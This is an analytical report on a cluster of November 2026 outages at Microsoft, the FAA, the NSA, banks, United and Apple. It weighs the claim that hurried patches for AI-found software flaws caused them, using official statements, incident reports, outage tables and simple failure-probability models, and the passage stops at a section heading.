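The explanation also reached the reporter indirectly, through people familiar with what executives and officials had told members of Congress. A statement that some recent changes were security fixes could easily have become a statement that security fixes caused the outages. The banks and the NSA also had some reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes an outage look like a result of diligence instead of a failure to test.

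Outsiders would find the story hard to check even if it is right. Flaws that a bank finds in its own programs do not normally appear in the CVE catalogue, so nobody outside the bank can compare the date of a fix with the date of the outage.

### Wednesday, 18 November

The next day, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia testified before the House Homeland Security Committee that there was no evidence that malicious activity had caused any of the outages. Raia said the FBI's cyber teams had been involved in the investigations "from day one" (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

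The officials repeatedly cited patching as a cause but, as Starks pointed out, they did not say that AI had found the flaws. Clayton came closest when he testified that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing" and attributed this to advances "in compute, and in applications". He may have had AI in mind, but his words could also describe ordinary growth in technology. Matishak reports that the officials blamed a mixture of emerging AI capabilities, aging infrastructure, and more patching and upgrades.

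*Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials also spoke of routine maintenance. Technicians normally schedule such work in advance, so an outage during it is poor evidence of a rush. The testimony supports the claim that people were changing systems when those systems failed, but it is much weaker support for the claim that AI-found flaws made those people hurry.

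Clayton was more specific about the NSA's outage. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he linked it that week to work on patching PHP, the programming language with the PHP2Shell flaws. Researchers had found those flaws with help from AI models, so his statement is the closest any official came to endorsing the patch velocity argument for a particular outage.

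Clayton also called the incidents "unrelated" to one another. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, objected that they were "not coincidences" and were connected to cybersecurity. He said that attacks were "exploding" and that everyone was "frantically patching systems".

Clayton and Walkinshaw could both be right, since the outages could have had separate technical causes while pressure to patch made all of them more likely. Showing this would require evidence that the pressure had affected each system, and at the hearing Walkinshaw described only the general situation. He also raised the deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget, so the dispute was partly about the administration's record. Mullin replied that new technology was allowing CISA to meet its mission, without saying what the technology was.

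Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more careful than Walkinshaw. He said it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching would cause more frequent outages, but he defended the "breakneck" pace of patching as vital to security. In terms of the timing model, he was saying that some extra breakage may be worth accepting if it prevents enough break-ins.

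Secretary of State Marco Rubio described part of the same mechanism to reporters in Manila. He said companies can cause a "short-term disruption" in how a system works when they patch flaws, according to Lichtenberg. But he also said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the outages were connected.

### How the claim became firmer

On the same Wednesday, CyberScoop reported in a headline a mounting consensus that patches for AI-found flaws had fueled the outages. In the article, Starks more cautiously called such patching "a contributing factor". Fortune, summarizing Forlini (2026), *A failure of implementation*, stated as fact that some patches for AI-found flaws "are causing system failures".

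Other reports still described the cause of the outages as uncertain. Five days later, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) summarized a Reuters report in which industry specialists said the outages "may be linked" to the speed of software changes.

The change is easiest to follow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In his article of 18 November, Segal wrote that all the public evidence suggested the outages were unconnected and had different technical causes. He called the idea that AI's discovery of flaws had contributed to them "speculation". Two weeks later, in the CFR podcast episode *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, he said that governments and companies were rushing to patch flaws "and that is creating outages".

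The host, James Lindsay, asked which outages he meant. Segal said that the Microsoft outage "seems to be" of that type and that the FAA's seemed to involve some kind of update. He cited no investigation of either. Microsoft had already traced its outage to a bug in a July update, so it was a weak example of a fix rushed out in November.

Lindsay summarized the conversation in a 3 December article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), writing that "many" of the outages had happened because organizations were patching flaws that AI had discovered. He stated plainly what had been Segal's "speculation" 15 days earlier, though CFR's evidence about particular outages had hardly changed.

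There is also less evidence for the argument than the number of people making it suggests. Warner and Himes sit on the committees that oversee the NSA, which was one of the two sources of the explanation that the Washington Sun reported. If either man learned of the explanation from the agency, his statement would not be independent confirmation. Perlroth took the Sun's report as support for her own thread, and Segal's first article quoted Warner.

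An independent inquiry could have settled some of this. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body created to examine the country's most serious cyber incidents, has been vacant since the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. As a result, the organizations that suffered the outages have mostly investigated themselves, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Robert Silvers, a former chair of the board, told Hanson that independent reviews were critical to helping others learn from such incidents.

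### The six premises

The full argument has six premises, and few of the people who made it asserted all of them.

| Premise | Who asserted it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI raises the number of flaws that people discover | Warner, Perlroth, the Sun's sources, Levy, Segal, Lindsay |
| 2. Fear of attack shortens the deadlines for fixing them | Warner, Perlroth, the Sun's sources, Walkinshaw, Levy, Segal |
| 3. Testing capacity does not keep up | Mostly left unstated; Lichtenberg comes closest |
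| 4. More hurried changes fail | Perlroth, the Sun's sources, Levy, Segal; Himes as a possibility |
| 5. These failures caused the November outages | The Sun's sources and Walkinshaw; Warner with a hedge; Levy and Lindsay for many of them |
| 6. The pattern will last | Perlroth; Himes as a possibility |

The evidence that AI increases vulnerability discovery is strong, although Perlroth's figure of three times last year's number depends on the period measured. A recount cited by Lichtenberg found 89,849 new CVE entries from January to October 2026, about 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. October's total was nearly four times that of a year earlier. IBM counted a 578 percent rise in disclosures for Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and Apache through September, but warned that its data did not establish that AI was the direct cause.

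Fear of attack was shortening deadlines. Lee (2026) reports in *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* that the hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money on the assumption of a "one-in-three chance" of an economically destabilizing attack within a year. Lee also reports that Anthropic was waiting less time before publishing the vulnerabilities it discovers, which gives maintainers less time to prepare a fix.

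Lindsay notes that, even as AI exposed more flaws, destructive attacks had recently become less common by some measures, including attacks with ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. The decline might mean that the danger was smaller than people believed, or that the hurried patching had worked.

Most of the speakers left testing out of the argument, but Lichtenberg wrote that faster exploitation leaves less time to test patches. This premise affects how many extra outages the argument can explain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 1 percent of them cause an outage, which gives ten outages. If security pressure raises the number of changes to 1,500 and testing keeps up, the company has 15 outages. If testing falls behind and the share of changes that cause an outage doubles to 2 percent, it has 30.

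Outages can therefore become more common even if staff test every patch as well as before. "More hurried changes fail" can mean that a larger number fail or that a larger share do, and the public statements seldom made clear which. None of the statements quoted here gave a change failure rate for 2026, which is needed to distinguish the two.

Levy gave one reason the share might rise. He told Lee that suddenly fixing an outdated system was like lifting the heaviest weights after six months away from the gym. An organization that has not changed a system for years has little recent experience of what might break. Lee thought the US government was especially exposed because decades-old systems still support tax collection and Social Security payments.

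Even if the first four premises are true, they do not establish that hurried fixes caused the November outages. In the example with 15 outages, 10 would have happened without extra pressure.

### Levy's broader version

Warner, the Sun's sources and Lindsay made the narrow version of the argument, which concerned fixes for flaws found by AI. In the interview that Alspach published on 25 November, Levy made a broader version, which covered all the preemptive work that organizations were doing because they expected more powerful AI attacks. He thought errors in this work were far more likely than attacks to have caused the recent disruption.

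Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a bank's login program, and programmers repair it in two days instead of the usual month. If the new code locks out customers, the outage fits the narrow version. Suppose instead that the bank's managers read the FBI's alert about Artex and order technicians to limit which machines can reach an important database. The technicians forget to allow access for the payroll server, and nobody gets paid on Friday. That outage fits only Levy's version, because nobody had found a flaw, with or without AI.

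Evidence that disproved the narrow version would not necessarily disprove Levy's, which assumes only that people fear attacks and change their systems in response, not that AI increases vulnerability discovery. If investigators found that no November outage involved a patch for an AI-found flaw, Levy could still be right about firewall rules, access lists and early upgrades.

However, his version is harder to test, because almost any change to a computer system improves security in some way. A new router, for example, speeds up a company's network and still gets patches, and companies seldom say publicly whether fear of AI attacks made them replace the old one sooner.

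Levy relied on what the affected organizations had disclosed, not on his own investigation. In Lee's column of 20 November, he described "all of these disruptions" as the industry's response to newly found flaws. In Alspach's interview, he made a narrower claim, that preemptive work explained "a lot" of what had happened but not necessarily everything. He gave the example of an attack through the software company Optimizely, which affected an estimated 180 organizations, as an exception.

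Levy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Sophos sells a service that watches customers' systems for attacks, and had recently launched another that helps them assess their security and decide what to improve. His account supports the case for buying both, since it implies that stronger attacks are coming and that companies may hurt themselves if they prepare badly.

Yet Levy rejected the explanation that would probably have frightened customers most. He said it was premature and even "harmful" to blame AI attackers for every disruption, and that effective defenses existed against current AI agents. His interest therefore gives more reason to doubt his estimate of how much disruption security work caused than his view that attacks did not cause most of it.

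### A passing stage or the new normal

Levy said of the disruption caused by preparation, "That will not necessarily be the stage that we occupy forever." He also expected attacks to increase, and told Lee that more flaws would come to light in 2027 than in 2026, so he was not necessarily predicting fewer outages. The stage could end because organizations have finished preparing, or because the attacks they are preparing for arrive.

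Lindsay was somewhat more hopeful. He expected turbulence in the near future while organizations repaired badly made software, but thought AI might eventually let them get ahead of attackers. He was less confident about smaller organizations and agencies, which may lack the money and skills to repair their systems at all.

Microsoft's leaders expected the trouble to continue. At a New York Times conference that November, chief executive Satya Nadella apologized for the company's outages and said that patches now had to be applied as soon as they became available, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. "That's going to create instability," he said, according to Lee. He also warned that some infrastructure would be "unpatchable", which presumably means that its owners will have to replace it. The following week, *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* (Hale, 2026)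 reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted people to prepare for mass outages to become normal.

Nadella and Smith know more than almost anyone about the difficulty of updating software on a large scale. They also stood to benefit from this explanation. If outages are an unavoidable result of defending against AI, customers have less reason to ask whether Microsoft tested its changes well enough. And the need to patch instantly does not explain an outage that Microsoft traced to a bug several months old.

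Before the outages, Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, had said that defenders should stop reacting to one episode at a time and improve their code and defenses "not once, but all the time", Axios reported. In May 2026 he warned that adversaries were ahead and that defenders had to catch up (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone*). Nakasone sits on the boards of OpenAI and WitnessAI, so he too has ties to companies with a stake in the subject.

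These remarks were about defense in general and did not predict outages. But if organizations follow his advice, they will keep changing their systems frequently even after they clear the present backlog of flaws. Whether that produces more outages depends on the change failure rate. Small, regular changes might fail less often than a rush of large ones, because technicians stay in practice and can more easily find the cause of a problem.

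Perlroth's forecast was the most pessimistic and the broadest. She called the November outages "just the opening chapter" and expected cascading failures, whether from attackers, bad updates or the accumulated complexity of software. Even if hurried patches cause very few outages, a wave of successful attacks would fulfill her prediction but not Nadella's, because he expected the instability to come from patching itself.

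## What the investigations found about each outage

By early December 2026, Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reported the causes of their outages, and officials had described the work that preceded the failure at the National Security Agency (NSA). The banks, United Airlines and Apple gave only short explanations in the first days.

An outage fits the narrow version of the patch velocity argument if a hurried patch for a flaw found by AI caused it. It fits Joe Levy's broader version if the cause was any change made out of fear of attack. An outage caused by a routine upgrade fits neither version.

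### Microsoft 365, 12 November

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, began to fail at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Microsoft spent another 12 hours clearing delayed email before it declared the incident resolved. Teams, SharePoint, Copilot and several security products also had problems.

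The effects varied by region and time. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026), he ranks the failure among the biggest in the service's history. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that no email was lost but advised people to check that important messages had arrived.

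The fault was in the network gateways, the servers that handle users' connections to Exchange Online. In July Microsoft released an update written specifically for them. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report, describes how the update caused lock contention inside Windows. A lock lets only one part of a program use certain data at a time, while other parts wait. A processor with more cores runs more parts at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. Under heavy load, the waiting used up the servers' processing power and memory.

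Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on machines with fewer cores, where the contention was milder. The update passed and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, names three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateways would normally have handled all three at once.

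The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14 percent, enough to give each remaining server about 16 percent more work. When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateways were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received five times its usual share.

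Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. Microsoft's usual ways of reversing a change did not work quickly on an update that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier Windows code.

It is unclear whether the July update was a security fix. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) calls it a "software fix", which could mean the repair of any fault, and the executive summary of Microsoft's final report does not state its purpose. According to the summary, the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows. Microsoft's monthly security patches go to ordinary Windows customers, so the update was probably not one of the hundreds of fixes in the July release, but it could still have removed a weakness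 that existed only in the gateways.

The update was more than three months old by November, so nobody was rushing it out then. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft hurried in July, because either time pressure or an outdated test laboratory could lead a team to skip tests on the newest machines. A longer test on the same weak machines would probably have missed the defect too.

### Air traffic, 13 November

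On Friday 13 November a contractor was replacing old network equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the new device began to flood the FAA's communications network with messages. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.

The contractor, L3Harris Technologies, runs the network for the government and was moving it from copper wires to optical fiber. *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop* (Burke and Narcisi, 2026) reports that the network's old Cisco routers dated from 2001 to 2006. The new device came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

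Early accounts disagreed about what was at fault. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the router had started to flood the network. HPE replied that its equipment "was working as configured". A person close to the incident told Burke and Narcisi that the device converted signals from copper to fiber and was not strictly a router. The person said it also had a multicast feature, which sends the same message to many recipients at once. Another source blamed the device's broadcasting feature, which they said should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers.

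As a precaution, the FAA switched off the same feature on more than 60 other Juniper devices and suspended further installations. As of 17 November, the FAA had not determined the root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026).

Two weeks later the FAA blamed both a faulty installation and a fiber-optic flaw, according to Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*. A combined cause would help explain why more than 60 similar devices had worked without incident. If the multicast feature alone could bring down the network, one of the earlier installations would probably have done so.

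The FAA's outage fits neither version of the argument. L3Harris was installing hardware, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called the replacement of about 2,000 old routers "ordinary course-of-business stuff". The company had already completed more than 70 percent of the planned conversion to fiber, so it had not started the program in response to the AI-found flaws of 2026.

The work may still have been careless. An executive at another technology company, who asked not to be named, questioned who had authorized it "in the middle of the day, on a Friday". The FAA answered that it usually does maintenance at major facilities at night, but this was a routine replacement at a remote site. It promised to review the timing of such work. Neither explanation, carelessness or routine maintenance, involves fear of an attack.

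### The NSA's classified network, 17 November

NSANet, the network NSA employees use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently on Tuesday 17 November. The agency told staff to stagger their arrivals at its Maryland headquarters and by evening had closed the campus to most of them, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. The network was working on Wednesday, but managers kept arrivals staggered because logging in put more load on it than anything else.

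The NSA's disruption lasted three days. In a statement on Tuesday, the first day, the agency said that its most important capabilities were still fully working. By Friday it was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to a recorded message to employees quoted by Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*.

Officials described the cause in several ways. The agency's statement referred to "scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed PHP patching, which he said in a television interview had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch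 them as expected". Several sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

These descriptions could all be accurate, because an agency can install a security patch along with other upgrades during scheduled maintenance. Clayton's statement is the most direct evidence in any of the November cases that a security patch disrupted a working system.

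He did not explain why the systems failed to come back. The new version of PHP may have been incompatible with the NSA's older programs, which would be a regression. Or the restart may have exposed a latent defect, such as a wrong setting saved months earlier that takes effect only when the machine starts. In that case, any restart would have caused the same trouble, although the patch was the reason for this restart.

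AI probably helped find the flaws. The obvious candidates are the two PHP2Shell flaws, which security companies found with help from AI models. But on 18 November Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had discovered the flaw the NSA was patching.

The evidence of haste is weaker. PHP's developers released the PHP2Shell patch on 21 October, 27 days before the network failed. CISA's 29 October deadline for civilian agencies did not cover national security systems such as NSANet. A classified internal network is also much harder for an attacker to reach than a public website. In the earlier timing example, an organization with a low daily chance of attack did best to wait about 23 days, so a delay of almost four weeks does not look reckless.

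The Washington Sun's sources, however, said the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. Four weeks may be a rush for an agency that has to test a large collection of old, custom programs. The agency may also have been installing a later PHP update. Knowing when it scheduled the maintenance and what testing it did beforehand would help show whether the work was rushed.

### The banks, United and Apple

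JPMorgan Chase had what Toropin and Tucker call a technical issue on Monday 16 November, with ripple effects in the financial system. The Washington Sun reported that banks had hurriedly repaired their own software, but if the trouble at Chase spread to other banks, their customers' difficulties would be evidence of one failure rather than of several banks each breaking their own systems in the same week.

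The Sun's second-hand report is still the only evidence that a security fix was involved, and it does not connect a particular fix to Chase's failure on Monday.

United Airlines said it had resolved an internal system outage that delayed departing flights. Its statement does not rule out a patch, a broken disk or an expired security certificate as the cause.

Apple acknowledged on its status page on 17 November that Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare had suffered full outages after an internal update. Apple's failure was therefore among those that followed a change, but "update" can also mean an ordinary upgrade, so the word does not show that Apple was patching a vulnerability.

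### How many cases fit the argument

The table marks a claim as "alleged" if it rests only on the Washington Sun's unnamed sources, whose account Stanciuc summarized.

| Incident | Stated cause | Security patch | AI-found flaw | Haste shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Latent defect from a July update, set off by maintenance, Teams traffic and peak load | Unclear; probably not a standard Windows patch | Not shown | No | Microsoft; Constantin |
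| Air traffic, 13 November | Faulty installation of a network device and a fiber-optic flaw | No | No | No | Global News; Burke and Narcisi |
| Banks, 16 November | Technical issue at Chase | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Toropin and Tucker; Stanciuc |
| United Airlines | Internal system outage | Unclear | Unclear | No | Toropin and Tucker |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unclear | Unclear | No | Toropin and Tucker |
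| NSA, from 17 November | Patching of PHP | Yes | Probably | Alleged | Matishak; CBS News; Stanciuc |

On the available evidence, none of the six cases meets every condition of the narrow version. The NSA case comes closest, and would meet them all if the agency was patching PHP2Shell and rushed the work.

The NSA outage is also the one case that fits Levy's broader version, because technicians were changing the system to protect it from attack. The FAA outage clearly fits neither version, and Microsoft's fits neither unless the July update turns out to have been a security measure. The outages at the banks, United and Apple cannot yet be classified.

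Further disclosures could change this count a good deal. If all the unclear details turned out to support the argument, five of the six cases, all but the FAA's, would fit the narrow version. If none of them did, only the NSA's case would fit even the broad version. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that "many" of the outages came from patches for AI-found flaws, although that may turn out to be true.

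The outages also differed greatly in size. Microsoft's affected 74 countries, and the FAA's stopped departures across the United States. These two have the fullest explanations, and neither includes a rushed security patch. The outage that best supports the rushed-patch argument was on a network that only NSA employees use.

### Old equipment and ordinary mistakes

The age of the FAA's network probably explains why a mistake in one small town could stop flights everywhere better than it explains the mistake itself. Officials quickly blamed old technology for the halt in air traffic, and Bedford said the FAA spends a billion dollars a year maintaining a telephone-style network designed in the 1980s. Routers that are 20 years old may also handle a flood of messages badly. But those routers had been carrying the FAA's traffic all that time, and the change on 13 November was the arrival of a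 new device.

The Microsoft defect was worse on newer machines with more cores, so age does not explain that outage. Microsoft missed the defect because the test machines were too weak. At the NSA, old programs could be why systems failed to restart after the PHP patch, but officials have not said so.

Ordinary errors in making changes account for more of the cases. In four of the six, a change to a system either caused the failure or introduced the defect behind it. Microsoft's defect came from an update, the FAA's flood from an installation, Apple's outages from another update and the NSA's from patching. This explanation doesn't depend on a rise in AI-found flaws, since organizations have always broken systems while changing them.

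The ordinary explanation is also compatible with the patch velocity argument, which is meant to explain why organizations make more changes or make them less carefully. An error in a hurried security patch is still a change error. But the ordinary explanation leaves open why so many failures came in the same week.

### AI-written code, automation and staff cuts

Nicole Perlroth had also blamed companies for adding AI tools to fragile systems, but the published causes provide little support for this. The FAA traced its flood of messages to a piece of network equipment, not to its new AI tool. Programmers made locking errors like Microsoft's long before AI models could write code, so the error doesn't show whether an AI model helped write the July update, though Microsoft's change records would.

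Older forms of automation made the Microsoft outage worse. The system that moved traffic away from failed gateways is meant to keep the service running when a few servers break. Because every gateway had the same defect, the system passed the overload from one server to the next. Microsoft said the automated recovery system was not designed for such a broad failure.

Representative James Walkinshaw had brought up the cuts at CISA. The cuts almost certainly did not directly cause any of these outages, because CISA did not operate the systems that failed. It advises other organizations and warns them about flaws, and a smaller staff could do less of both, but Microsoft and L3Harris did not need CISA's advice to test a gateway update or configure a network device.

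Cuts inside the affected organizations would matter more. A team that has lost experienced engineers may have nobody left who remembers how an old router reacts to multicast messages. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition knew of one company that was handling many more flaws than before with fewer people. Testing whether this explains the November outages would require staffing figures for the teams that made the changes, which the published accounts do not include.

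### Coincidence and attention

The outages may also have happened close together by chance. Random events cluster more often than most people expect, and how much this cluster matters depends on how common such outages normally are.

The best baseline would be a count of serious outages at large organizations over several years, using the same rules throughout. Microsoft's record is a partial substitute, and it includes several major failures before April 2026, when the number of AI-found flaws began to rise. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, disrupted Microsoft 365 for more than eight hours, according to Microsoft's customer notice *MO1181369* (2025). CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) covers the long January failure and three other problems that month, one of which Microsoft blamed on another company's network.

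On 24 July Microsoft ended a disruption in North America by reversing a networking change, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026). That change was separate from the July gateway update, which stayed in place until November. On 31 August a configuration problem in authentication, the process that checks users' identities, spread through many Microsoft 365 services. The software vendor Messageware reports that full recovery took about 48 hours.

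These incidents cannot be used to estimate how often outages occur, because they are only examples and some minor failures never reach the news. But Microsoft 365 did have long, widespread outages before AI began finding large numbers of software flaws. Configuration problems caused at least three of them, so the November outage had several precedents.

Any estimate of the chance of a cluster depends on assumed numbers. Suppose large organizations have 50 outages a year serious enough for national news, and that these are independent and equally likely on any day. If the year is divided into 61 six-day periods, the chance that at least one contains six or more outages is about 1 percent. With 100 outages a year, the chance rises to about a third. Counting any six days in a row, instead of fixed periods, would raise both figures.

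The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as newsworthy, and that standard may have dropped during the week. Reporters who do not normally cover email servers became interested in them. Redmond received calls from a Los Angeles television station, the New York Post and an Indian business channel, which he says does not normally happen. After the Microsoft and FAA outages, smaller ones seemed to be part of a series. The Associated Press article by Toropin and Tucker mentions a delay at United alongside the national halt in air traffic. In a quieter week, United's problem might have interested only its passengers and the business press.

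Media attention does not explain the whole cluster, because the Microsoft and FAA outages, which happened one day apart, would have been major news at any time. But chance is a much more plausible explanation for two large failures on consecutive days, with unrelated technical causes, than for six. Coincidence, along with a lower threshold for coverage, is a reasonable explanation for the timing, while errors in making changes explain most of the individual failures.

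### Could patching have caused the outages indirectly?

Supporters of the patch velocity argument can reply that this case-by-case test is too strict. An organization with many security fixes to install may take more servers out of service to install them. It may also move its best engineers from routine work to patching and review other changes less. The pressure to patch could then lead to an outage even though no patch was the immediate cause.

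One of the conditions that set off the defect in the Microsoft outage was planned maintenance, which had taken gateways out of service. Two days before the outage, on 10 November, Microsoft had released its monthly security patches, with more than ten times as many fixes as was usual a year earlier. If the gateways were offline for those patches, security work would have contributed directly to the outage, and the heavier patching load might have kept more of them offline than usual.

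Microsoft's final report calls the work planned maintenance, but the preliminary report, according to Constantin, attributed the missing 14 percent to an unrelated issue from the day before. Neither description identifies the work as patching, and data centers also take servers offline to replace hardware, move equipment or install ordinary upgrades, so the evidence does not show that these servers were being patched. Their maintenance records should give the reason for the work and the date it was scheduled.

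For the FAA outage, the useful records would be the work order for El Dorado and the assignments of L3Harris's engineers. They might show that the company had moved experienced network staff to urgent security work and left the El Dorado replacement to a less experienced team. If the same people had been doing these replacements on the same schedule for years, strain from patching would be an unlikely cause.

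A wider test would cover changes unrelated to security. Suppose a company makes 1,000 routine changes a month, and 1 percent of them normally cause an outage. If its engineers are so busy with patches that the figure rises to 1.5 percent, the company will have 15 outages a month instead of 10. A count limited to outages that followed a patch would exclude the five extra outages, even though the patching load caused them.

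If this indirect version is right, the change failure rate for routine work should have risen after April 2026, and risen most in organizations where the number of security fixes grew fastest. Companies could check this against their own records if they classified failed changes the same way before and after April. They would also have to allow for other developments in those months, such as layoffs or greater use of AI-written code. If routine changes failed no more often than before, strain on staff would be a poor explanation. Strain on capacity would need a separate check, because a shortage of working servers can bring down a service even when nobody has made a mistake.

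## Whether outages will become more common

Hurried patching could cause more outages in 2027 even if it caused none of those in November 2026. Whether it does depends on how many changes organizations make and how often those changes fail.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose an organization makes *n* deployments a month, and each has a chance *p* of causing an outage, independently of the others. The chance that one deployment goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one outage during the month is therefore

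1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A company that makes 20 deployments a month, with 0.5 percent of deployments causing an outage, has about a 10 percent chance of an outage in any month and averages one about every ten months. If it makes 60 deployments a month and 1 percent cause an outage, the chance rises to about 45 percent and the average interval falls to about seven weeks. Tripling the deployments alone would raise the monthly chance to 26 percent, and doubling the failure rate alone would raise it to 18 percent.

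A company can also lose service because a supplier's deployment fails. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, reports in its undated *The Hidden Costs of Downtime Action Guide* that 63 percent of the IT operations and engineering leaders it surveyed said third parties caused them downtime often or very often. If the company in the first case relies on ten suppliers with the same number of deployments and failure rate, and a failure at any of them stops its work, its monthly chance of an outage rises from 10 percent to about 67 percent.

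The formula assumes that failures are independent, but organizations often install the same update within days of each other. Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in" while others discovered whether they broke anything. He writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, a Fortune commentary (Goldstein, 2026), that "we no longer have that luxury". Beattie and colleagues warned in 2002 that this delay works only if somebody else installs the patch first. If everyone installs a faulty patch on the first day, the average company may have only slightly more outages than before, but many companies will have them at the same time.

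### What faster discovery changes

Faster discovery can raise both *n* and *p*. Emergency updates, separate updates for each product that contains a flawed library, and extra hardening raise *n*, while shorter tests and larger packages raise *p*.

Vendors keep *n* down by bundling fixes, but each fix still carries its own risk. Let *d* be the chance that the act of deployment causes an outage, for instance because a server doesn't restart, and *q* the chance that any single fix does. If an organization installs *K* fixes in *n* deployments, its chance of at least one outage is

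1 − (1 − d)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᴷ

Bundling fixes reduces only the risk from deployment itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each deployment has a 0.4 percent chance of causing an outage and each fix adds a 1 in 10,000 chance. A company that installs 100 fixes in 20 deployments then has about a 9 percent chance of an outage. That chance rises to about 17 percent with 1,000 fixes in 20 deployments, and to about 59 percent with 1,000 fixes in 200 deployments.

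Windows is close to the bundled case. ManageEngine's *Known issues in Microsoft Patches*, a software vendor's copy of Microsoft's notices, lists two cumulative updates for Windows Server 21H2 in both October and November 2026. One regular update a month had become two, while the number of fixes had grown about tenfold in a year. Microsoft had already issued extra Windows updates in October 2025 and March 2026 to repair regressions, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

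### How often changes fail

Most measurements of how often software changes fail come from teams that write and release their own software. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, from a company that sells tools for measuring such teams, gives an industry benchmark of 4 percent. Many organizations are now about three percentage points above or below that, and DX says that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. For a team that makes 20 deployments a month, the chance of at least one failure that month is 18 percent if the failure rate is 1 percent, and 77 percent if it is 7 percent.

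These rates can't be used to predict national outages. Programmers may reverse a failed change before most customers notice it, and installing Microsoft's patches is different from releasing one's own code.

A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, suggests one reason failure rates might differ more between organizations. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) wrote in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that AI amplifies what is already there, so strong teams become more efficient. *State of DevOps 2025*, Watts's review of the survey, adds that AI magnifies dysfunction in struggling teams. The industry's average failure rate could therefore stay near 4 percent while the weakest organizations had more outages.

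There is less evidence about security patches. Beattie and colleagues' count of faulty patches ended in 2001, and no published study seems to give a comparable figure for 2026. Microsoft lists known faults in its Windows updates and the update in which each began. The examples below come from Microsoft's *Resolved issues Windows 11 25H2*, from a forum's copy of that list, *Known and Resolved issues for Windows 11 version 25H2*, and from ManageEngine. The flaw counts cover all Microsoft products that month.

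| Windows update | Flaws Microsoft fixed that month | What stopped working for some users | Days from update to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | about 170 | USB mice and keyboards in the recovery system | 6 |
| 10 March 2026 | 84 | Microsoft account sign-ins to Teams Free and other apps | 11 |
| 12 May 2026 | 138 | Installation of the update itself | 14 |
| 13 October 2026 | about 1,400 | Closing of some database connections | Unrepaired after 36 |
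| 10 November 2026 | about 1,100 to 1,200 | Some Windows activation commands | 3 |

Microsoft's updates already caused regressions when they contained about a tenth as many fixes. The January 2026 update also broke connections to some of Microsoft's remote desktops. Nearly all monthly updates may already have broken something for somebody, in which case the share could hardly rise. To see whether the damage is growing, researchers would need to know how many machines each fault affects and whether it stops a service. Microsoft's notices describe the kinds of machines at risk but don't give the number affected.

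### The Windows activation failures of November 2026

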